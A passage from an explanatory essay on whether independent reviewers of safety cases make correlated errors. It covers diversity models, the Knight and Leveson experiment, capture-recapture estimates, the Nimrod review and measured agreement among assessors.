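How many flaws a panel misses also depends on how it combines its members' findings. The table is for a panel that acts on every flaw that any member reports. If a panel of three acts only on flaws that most members report, it misses 12% of the flaws instead of 7.4%. It misses 97% of the hard flaws, while a single reviewer misses 90%. As such a panel grows, it gets closer to catching all the easy flaws and none of the hard ones.

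One remedy is to have the reviewers use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If reviewer A misses a flaw with probability θ₁ and reviewer B with probability θ₂, then

P(both miss) = E(θ₁)E(θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is negative if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose B's method makes A's ten hard flaws easy, but makes ten of the others hard. Each reviewer still misses 18 flaws, but together they now miss only 2.6, fewer than the 3.2 expected if their misses were independent.

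Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two railway signalling programs. Researchers had put eight known faults in each program and asked computer science students to find them, either by reading the code or testing the program. The analysis covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. In one program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another fault that 28% of the testers missed. From proportions like these, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would both miss 25.3% of the faults in that program, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If checkers and testers had missed faults independently, the figure for the mixed pair would have been 21.7%. In the other program, the mixed pair did about as well as independence predicted and still better than two checkers.

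This is a small study, with sixteen faults and no professional reviewers. The researchers also calculated the results for pairs by assuming that two people err independently on any given fault. But they knew where the faults were, so they could see which ones more than one person missed, a test that reviewers of real safety cases rarely get.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether people who work separately make independent errors. In the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each had to write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with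 each other, and they knew why this mattered.

Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if each program had failed just as often but independently of the others. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

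About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

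Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who championed the multi-version approach, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the programmers had followed no disciplined development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published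 failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment cited against them had tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, with one of the critics on the team, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson also addressed the idea that better testing would have removed the shared faults. Another study, by Shimeall and Leveson, had found that extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who write tests may well make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, a reviewer who checks a safety case by looking for the usual problems may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote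 it.

The reply seems convincing on whether the failures were independent. It is much less clear how large the effect would be elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Reviewing a safety argument is also a different task from writing a few hundred lines of Pascal. But anyone who wants to multiply two reviewers' error rates now has to explain why their errors would be independent when the students' errors weren't. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify that assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable. The question has become practical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with this, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version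 programming?* (2026).

### The effective number of opinions

When assessors give numerical estimates, we can calculate how much their shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose n assessors each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of k independent assessors would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

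k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twelve experts whose errors correlate at 0.4 are therefore worth about 2.2 independent experts. As the panel grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent experts. The second expert adds the equivalent of 0.43 of an independent expert, and the twelfth adds 0.02.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, give a surprising answer to how much another correlated expert adds: "usually very little".

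In the example with 90 easy and ten hard flaws, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.39. The formula applies to averages of estimates, not to combined lists of flaws, but combining lists gives a similar result. Twelve reviewers together miss 2.8% of the flaws, while two reviewers with independent misses would miss 3.2%.

Spending money on making the experts more different may therefore be better than spending it on adding more of them. If the correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.1, four experts would be worth about three independent ones, which is more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.4. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, similarly calls for either training that gives experts relatively independent opinions or methods of combining opinions that account for the dependence.

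The correlation between the experts' errors, ρ, is hard to measure. We can't infer it from their agreement, since they may agree because they are right. To measure it, we need to know the true answers to at least some of the questions they were asked.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Reviewers' lists of flaws can also be used to estimate how many flaws nobody has found, with a technique from biology called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If 60% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish.

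Software inspectors do the same with faults. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. In general,

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.

The two lists contain 23 different flaws, so two appear to remain.

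Now suppose the safety case has five more flaws of a kind that neither reviewer knows to look for. The reviewers' lists and the estimate of 25 would stay the same, but seven flaws would remain unfound instead of two. The calculation cannot include flaws that neither reviewer could have found.

Flaws that are merely hard to find also distort the result. In the example with 100 flaws, each reviewer finds 82 on average, and 73 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is 82 × 82 / 73, or about 92. The reviewers have found 91 flaws between them, so the estimate implies that one remains, when there are nine. The estimated total is only 8% too low, but the number used to decide whether to stop looking is the estimate of what remains, and that is too low by a factor of eight.

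The railway data show that the estimate can be too low or too high. The program where checkers and testers had trouble with different faults contained eight faults. The average results for two checkers give an estimated total of 6.7, and those for a checker and a tester give 9.2. The mixed pair finds more faults but has fewer in common, and a smaller overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many remain.

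Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real software inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. That version should help with the hard-to-find flaws in the example, but not with flaws that nobody can see.

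Agreement can also be misleadingly reassuring in capture-recapture. If both reviewers submit the same list of 15 flaws, the formula gives a total of 15, with none left to find. The lists may match because the reviewers found every flaw, or because they worked through the same checklist. Latent class models have much the same problem, since they also treat unexplained agreement as a sign of accuracy.

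### When unanimity weakens the evidence

Extra agreement among assessors may add little support for a conclusion. It can even make the conclusion less credible if there is some chance that the assessors are not really assessing anything.

Suppose each assessor accepts 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. With probability 0.05, however, all of them simply follow the developer, who says that the system is safe. If n assessors accept the system, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this result is for a safe system than for an unsafe one, is

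(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Unanimous acceptances | Likelihood ratio | If nobody ever followed the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 410 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.4 million |

Someone who starts with even odds that the system is safe should be 93% confident after four acceptances, but only 88% confident after ten. An unsafe system would almost never get ten favourable results from real assessments, and even a safe one would get them only about a third of the time. If the system is unsafe, then, the assessors were almost certainly following the developer. As the number of acceptances grows, it becomes more likely that the assessors were doing this and that their acceptances carry no information.

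In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect using police line-ups, among other examples. They took error rates from experiments with witnesses and assumed a small chance that the line-up was biased, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. They also mention a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict.

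In the safety example, a rejection shows that the assessors are not all following the developer. A four-to-one vote for acceptance therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 51, while a unanimous vote by five assessors gives only 12. This difference partly depends on assuming that followers never reject anything. If each follower rejects 2% of the time by accident, the ratios are about 30 and 13. Under the original assumptions, a unanimous vote in a panel of three or four is stronger evidence than a vote with one rejection, so agreement between two or three reviewers is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

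In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén makes a similar argument about scientific experts. He considers a layperson who already knows that most experts accept a theory and wants to know how much further evidence the size of the majority provides. If the remaining experts just adopted the majority view, their support adds no evidence, and such conformity tends to produce unanimity. In one example, the layperson thinks there is a 1% chance that the remaining experts conformed, and expects each of them to be right 90% of the time if they judge for themselves. Support from 95 out of 100 experts is then stronger evidence than support from all 100, which is about as strong as support from 86.

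Dellsén's claim that dissent helps applies only when independent experts would be reasonably likely to disagree even if the theory were true. This excludes questions on which experts are hardly ever wrong, such as whether the Earth is round. It probably also excludes obvious errors in a safety case. If ten assessors all notice that a calculation uses the wrong units, their agreement is not suspicious.

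Both arguments are based only on the number of votes, without the reasons for them. This is a serious limitation for safety reviews, where the one assessor who rejects the case may have found a decisive flaw. A vote of four to one should make us more confident that the assessors were thinking, but we still have to read the objection before we conclude that the system is safe.

### Where shared blind spots come from

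Assessors can make the same mistakes because they have had the same training. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests that experts find errors largely by recognising cues they have learned, so they may miss unfamiliar kinds of flaw. Omissions are especially hard to find. A fault tree, for example, is a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause an accident. A wrong number in the diagram is there for reviewers to see, but a missing branch gives them nothing to recognise unless they have seen similar omissions before.

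Experience doesn't necessarily correct shared mistakes. Strigini argues that people become experts by working on many similar problems and then learning the right answers. Reviewers of very reliable systems seldom learn the right answers, so they presumably get much of their knowledge from standards and other reviewers. A standard that leaves out bypassed trips can therefore lead all of them to overlook the problem, just as an incomplete checklist can.

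Reviewers also tend to read the same evidence, which the developer has selected and written up. In the invented chemical plant, the 400 tests used a clean sensor line. If the test report didn't mention this, ten careful reviewers could read it without learning that the sensor might get blocked. Reviewers with different backgrounds would help only if one of them thought to ask about the sensor line or gathered new evidence, as the assessors with the GPS jammer did in Ladkin's example.

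A reviewer who recalculates the developer's results may use the same model of the plant, the same simulation software or the same failure data. Recalculating can reveal arithmetic mistakes, but if both calculations use a plant model that leaves out a way for a valve to stick, both will miss it. Language models used as reviewers can also share errors.

Money can push assessors' errors in the same direction. If the developer pays for an independent assessment, an assessor who wants more work has some reason to be lenient, and so does every other assessor in the same position. Even an honest assessor may be lenient when the evidence is ambiguous and rejecting the case would be more unpleasant than accepting it.

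Finally, reviewers often know who has already approved the case. A regulator with little time may reasonably look less closely at a section that an independent assessor has accepted. But the assessor may have looked at it less closely because the regulator was going to review it later. Dellsén gives an example of such deference from physics. After the respected physicist René Blondlot announced in the early twentieth century that he had discovered a new form of radiation, N-rays, several other French physicists reported seeing them too, even though N-rays don't exist.

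Keeping reviewers apart until they have written down their conclusions prevents this kind of deference, but it does little to prevent errors that come from common training or shared evidence. Separation can also make mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Safety reviewers who never talk to the designers could likewise misunderstand the system.

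### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had several of these problems. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank.

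Three organisations had worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer and had to accept the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the project team's independent adviser. In principle, this arrangement provided two separate checks on the manufacturer's work.

According to Haddon-Cave, people at BAE Systems, at QinetiQ and in the project team all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for over thirty years. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The project team relied on BAE Systems and on QinetiQ's support, and left much of the work to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading BAE Systems'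 reports.

All three missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case listed a possible fire in that compartment but rated the risk as tolerable, partly because it treated fuel leaks as improbable. The Royal Air Force's own inquiry later found that the fleet had averaged about forty fuel leaks a year. A reviewer could have found this error by comparing the safety case with the maintenance records, without any special insight into the design.

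Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because an aircraft had crashed, so we cannot use the case to estimate how often reviews fail in this way. But it shows how little a second and third approval can add. QinetiQ had not read the reports, so its support added no information about whether the analysis was right, yet the project team still treated that support as a reason to accept the work.

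## Measured agreement among people reviewing safety arguments

Engineers who write and assess safety cases rely on second opinions. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). The interviewees' most common ways of gaining confidence in a case were having other people review it, looking for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument) and comparing it with a checklist. Some practitioners also treat agreement itself as a source of confidence. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), and one of them, a software developer, recommended that a diverse team discuss the safety case until they agree.

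Few researchers have measured how much reviewers of safety arguments agree. Four studies that measured this had between two and twelve reviewers each, and none had known correct answers to compare the reviewers' judgments with.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked twelve experts from several European countries to judge how likely a safety function was to fail on demand. All of them knew safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing and assessing them. The function came from a public case study by Cemsis, a European nuclear research project.

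The experts gave their judgements in four phases. In the first, they saw a 20-minute presentation about the system and the function. In the second, they could ask for more information, which the organisers gave only to the person who asked. In the third, the organisers presented all of this information to the whole group. In the fourth, a Delphi phase, the experts could discuss their decisions with each other. This is a good design because experts can disagree when they know different things or when they judge the same facts differently. After the third phase, only the second reason should have remained.

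Three of the experts were doubters, who gave the function a very high failure probability. The rest were about 90% confident that it met safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or better. SIL 2 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per demand, and SIL 1, the next level down, covers those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Yet the confident group's mean failure probability was 0.01, on the boundary between the two levels. The wording suggests that both the 90% and the mean leave out the doubters.

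A group can be 90% confident of SIL 2 and still have such a high mean failure probability because a small chance of a very bad system raises the mean a lot. If 90% of someone's belief is spread over failure probabilities that average 0.003, the other 10% only has to average 0.073 for the overall mean to reach 0.01.

Bloomfield and colleagues also calculated the worst case for an expert who states only one level of confidence. Let x be the expert's doubt that the failure probability is below y. At worst, the function fails with probability y if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

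(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If an assessor is 90% confident that a system meets SIL 2 or better, the worst-case probability that it fails on demand is 0.109, or about 1 in 9. Stronger claims require much more confidence. An expert who wants to guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 by arguing for 1 in 10,000 has to be 99.91% confident of the stronger figure. Two assessors who both write "SIL 2" may therefore have very different risks in mind if one is much more confident than the other.

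Deciding how to treat the three doubters is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues don't state the doubters' estimates in the text, but suppose each doubter said 1 in 10 and each of the other nine said 1 in 100. The average of all twelve would be 0.0325, well inside SIL 1, but the median would be 0.01, as would the average without the doubters. The panel's conclusion would therefore depend on how the organisers chose to combine the answers. Dropping the doubters would also increase the measured agreement without anyone having changed their mind.

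If the doubters had noticed a real weakness in the function, dropping them would remove the only correct answers. But they may have given high numbers to protest that the evidence was too thin, in which case their figures were not really estimates and shouldn't be averaged. Nobody could check which answers were correct, because the function's true failure probability was unknown. The published account is brief because the experiment mainly served to support the use of a skewed distribution, and there seems to be no fuller report. Without the doubters' reasons, it would be better to report the two groups separately than to pool them into a figure that perhaps none of the twelve believed.

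### Rating the same car hazards four times

In the car industry, *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested whether groups of experts give the same hazard the same rating. Under ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, analysts rate each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The levels run from QM, which adds no requirements from the standard, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. If none of the ratings is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D and anything lower gives QM.

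Twelve specialists from North America and Europe, in three groups of four, rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. They considered two events, the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it shouldn't. Each group discussed both events in four rounds of 25 minutes. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderators. Before the third round, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability based on factors such as speed and distance.

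| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought the collision needed no special measures under the standard, while the other two chose the second-strictest level. The groups all agreed only in the last round, when they gave the braking event an A. Even then, two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. An A requires the severity, exposure and controllability ratings to total 7, so the third group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did.

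It is unclear whether the rules helped, because by the fourth round the experts had already spent more than an hour on the same two events, and no comparison group continued without rules. Controllability ratings varied more after the rules were introduced. Khastgir and colleagues had provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings varied more than the other two ratings for the collision. The participants explained that they had made different assumptions about the pod and interpreted the rules differently.

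Even if the rules had succeeded, the study would only have shown that groups could follow them consistently. Khastgir and colleagues told the participants not to question whether the rules were valid, and they acknowledge that validity was not their focus. Under one rule, a pod that can brake hard and is less than six metres and one second from a collision is rated as harder to control below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h. This looks odd, because a slower pod needs less time to stop. Groups that applied this rule perfectly would all agree on a questionable rating. Khastgir and colleagues plan to revise the rules until the ratings fully converge, but this would not necessarily reveal such a problem.

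### Two reviewers looking for fallacies

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in which two of the researchers independently searched three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. One case was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, another for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole. The reviewers marked each passage they thought contained a fallacy, then discussed their notes and agreed on a joint list.

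| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Joint list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Both reviewers had found only 8 of the 45 fallacies on the joint lists, or 18%. Some of the difference comes from how they counted. The vertical separation case repeated one faulty inference 15 times, and B marked every instance while A stopped after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 fallacies, of which both reviewers found 5, or 16%, so the counting method has little effect on the overlap.

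The two reviewers agreed that the waste store case was the most convincing of the three. They also agreed that the vertical separation case contained ambiguous language, and each marked two examples, but not the same two. If they had reported only general impressions, they would have seemed to agree far more than they did.

The study had two reviewers, who read only the main diagrams in two of the three cases. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to compile a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure their consistency. The paper suggests that reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies in the vertical separation case because of a stronger background in logic. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 20 fallacies for the whole-airspace case, six of which the reviewers would have missed. For the vertical separation case, with the repeated inference counted once, it gives 48,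 compared with the 15 the reviewers found. That estimate is little better than a guess because it depends on a single fallacy that both reviewers found.

The study also had no independent test of what counts as a fallacy. The reviewers kept a passage on the joint list if they both accepted the complaint after discussing it. They dropped one of A's three complaints about the waste store because they later agreed that the reasoning was sound. They may well have been right, but the evidence for this is again their agreement.

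### Scoring machine-generated doubts

A larger set of judgements comes from Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), who had the language model GPT-4 write 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beam. Safety experts scored each defeater on how well it explained what the flaw was, where in the argument it occurred and why it mattered. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

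For example, one defeater was that nobody had analysed the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine learning system, so its failures might be hard to predict. It scored 1 for "what" because the doubt was vague, 0 for "where" because it wasn't tied to a particular claim, and 2 for "why".

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated kappa for the scores of two reviewers. (Slides by Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, mention three reviewers.)

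| Component | Cruise control, 75 defeaters | CERN, 97 defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed most about "where", perhaps because a defeater either names a specific claim or doesn't. They agreed least about "why", which requires judging whether the reasoning is good.

The lowest kappa shows how lopsided scores affect the calculation. For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. One reviewer gave a single 0, 19 ones and 55 twos. The other gave a single 0, 24 ones and 50 twos. If they had distributed these scores at random, they would both have given a 2 to 55/75 × 50/75 = 48.9% of the defeaters, and both a 1 to 19/75 × 24/75 = 8.1%. Matching zeros add almost nothing, so the agreement expected by chance is 57%, and

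κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Most of the chance agreement comes from both reviewers' preference for the top score, two. If they had used all three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 42 matches would have given a kappa of 0.34. But this preference does not fully explain the result, because with the same number of zeros, ones and twos, the reviewers could have agreed on as many as 70 defeaters, which would have given a kappa of 0.84. The standard error is about 0.13, so the reviewers' true agreement may be slightly better than chance but is unlikely to be high.

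The reviewers differed on 44% of these scores. If each defeater has one correct score, their average error rate was therefore at least 22%. Their totals were similar despite this disagreement, with one giving the top score to 73% of the defeaters and the other to 67%. Viger's slides report that about 52% of all the defeaters were concrete in every component. Two reviewers could produce very similar percentages while disagreeing about which defeaters met that standard.

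### Training a program on the reviewers' agreement

Rohlinger and colleagues wanted to replace these inconsistent scores with more objective ones from a program. In the process, they defined a correct score in terms of agreement.

The researchers first picked out the defeaters on which the two reviewers had given the same "what" and "why" scores. They trained the program on these, plus a few others added to balance the scores, and it learned to reproduce the reviewers' shared scores. There were 32 defeaters for the cruise control and 42 for CERN. If both reviewers had given higher scores to defeaters that merely sounded technical, the program would have learned to do the same.

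They then tested the program on the disputed defeaters, 42 for the cruise control and 50 for CERN. Since these had no shared score, they compared the program with each reviewer separately and also calculated a "general" result, which seems to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. They measured success with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the program is usually right when it gives a particular score and also gives that score to most of the defeaters that should get it. The version they considered best overall averaged 0.84 on the general measure, but only between 0.43 and 0.69 against individual reviewers.

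It is easy to match at least one reviewer when the two disagree. For the cruise control's "why" scores, the published figures imply that one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2 on 31 of the 42 test defeaters. Any program that answers 1 or 2 will match one of them on all 31. The simplest program got an F1 of 0.88 on this component, and none of the more elaborate versions did better. The simplest program's published results are what we would expect if it had given every defeater a 2.

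Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program improved kappa by about 40%. On the disputed "why" scores for the cruise control, kappa was −0.50 between the two reviewers, compared with −0.09 and 0.10 between the program and each of them. But the reviewers' kappa was so low because the test left out most of the defeaters they had agreed on. Over all 75 defeaters, their kappa was −0.02. A program that gave every defeater a 2 would have had a kappa of zero with each reviewer, which is about the same improvement. The program did better on the "what" scores, where its kappa with each reviewer was 0.34, compared with 0.02 between the reviewers.

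Cheng and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they analysed their interviews. They removed the themes on which kappa between the coders was below 0.6, and kappa for the remaining themes averaged 0.83. This is a reasonable way to choose themes that people can identify consistently, but it doesn't show that the coders would have agreed as well on everything the practitioners talked about.

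A consistent program could still be useful, for instance to sort a long list of defeaters before people read them. But Rohlinger and colleagues go further and say their program offers an objective perspective. They define "correctness" as how well the scores match the reviewers' judgements, and nobody checked whether defeaters with high scores were more likely to identify a real weakness in the safety case.

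### What persuades assessors to accept evidence

Assessors disagree partly because they consider different things when deciding whether to trust a piece of evidence. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) summarise their earlier interviews with safety experts, who varied substantially in how they assessed evidence. Experienced experts often started with an overall opinion of whether the evidence was complete and appropriate, and gave their reasons only when questioned further.

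Many of those reasons concerned where the evidence came from. An assessor reviewing a hazard log, the project's list of known hazards, might ask who compiled it, what method and tools they used and whether someone independent checked it. Nair and colleagues group these questions under trustworthiness. They separate them from appropriateness, which is whether the log supports the claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards.

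Judging evidence by its source is sensible when an assessor can't repeat the work, but it can make assessors agree for a reason unrelated to the system's safety. Two assessors who trust a well-known testing firm will tend to accept its report, and neither may notice that the firm tested the wrong version of the software.

Nair and colleagues compared the experts' reasons with 16 assessment checklists, most of them public, from aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. The checklists added only three factors to the structure the researchers had built from the interviews, which suggests that it covers what assessors usually consider. This overlap is weaker evidence that assessors consider the right things, because the experts may have learned what to look for from similar checklists.

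### Calculating confidence instead

Researchers have also proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Typically, an analyst assigns numbers to the pieces of evidence, and a formula combines them into a figure for the overall safety claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such techniques and found that most were supported only by a worked example with a plausible answer, and that just two had any empirical assessment.

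In one of these assessments, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge example steps of safety arguments on a five-point scale. The students were split into three groups, and each group judged a different type of step. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points.

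The experimenters measured the technique's accuracy by how well it matched the students' answers, which might have been wrong. They had also used those answers to set some of the technique's parameters. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique may fit the examples used to develop it but fail on others, and that experienced professionals may judge arguments differently from students.

The other assessment surveyed 21 safety experts about the technique Nair and colleagues had developed. After a presentation, 13 agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway object that survey participants sometimes try to please the researchers. It is also unclear how the experts could have known whether the technique would improve accuracy, since nobody had tested this.

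Graydon and Holloway also looked for examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and found them for nine of the twelve. In some, the calculation hid missing or contrary evidence. The other three techniques were not properly tested, because two came without a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for constructing a fair counterexample.

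The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed several years later also preferred qualitative methods. Their concerns about quantitative methods included the extra work, the lack of guidance and whether the methods could be trusted. It seems reasonable to prefer review by other people to an untested formula, although there is also little evidence that such reviews find the important flaws.

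### Planting flaws in safety arguments

A direct way to test reviewers is to insert known flaws into a safety argument and count how many they find. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of this kind, in which students and professional engineers would mark the arguments they considered fallacious. Only some participants would use the new list of fallacies, to test whether it made reviewers more accurate. No results seem to have been published. The experiment on railway signalling software used known faults, but they were in programs, not safety arguments.

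Of the studies of safety arguments, the one by Viger and colleagues comes closest to having a criterion for correctness. The developers of the two safety cases confirmed that 25% of the machine-generated defeaters raised reasonable doubts or identified errors in the argument. Their judgment is more informative than whether two reviewers gave the same score, because they know their systems. But they also have an interest in their own safety case and may share the assumptions that led to a flaw. Their answers help show how many of the defeaters were worth raising, but not whether the argument has flaws that no defeater mentioned.

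Planting flaws in safety arguments would let us measure how many each reviewer misses and how often two reviewers miss the same one. We need both to judge the value of a second review. The test would have to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 48% to 85%.

Experimenters who invent the flaws they plant in a safety case can include only those they have thought of, so they might leave out the kind that the whole profession overlooks. They could instead take flaws from safety cases that investigators examined after an accident, such as the Nimrod safety case's judgement that fuel leaks were improbable, and move them to an unfamiliar system so that reviewers don't recognise them.

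## Benchmark exercises in which independent teams analysed the same plant

Safety cases often rest on a risk analysis, which estimates how frequently each kind of accident will happen and how much harm it will do. In a benchmark exercise, several qualified teams receive the same documents and analyse the same installation separately. Unlike reviewers, the teams produce their own figures instead of judging someone else's. The spread between these figures indicates how much a safety case might have changed if the developer had hired other analysts.

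### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams from six European countries analysed a real ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a site with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. They visited the site once, and the organisers made sure that they all received the same information.

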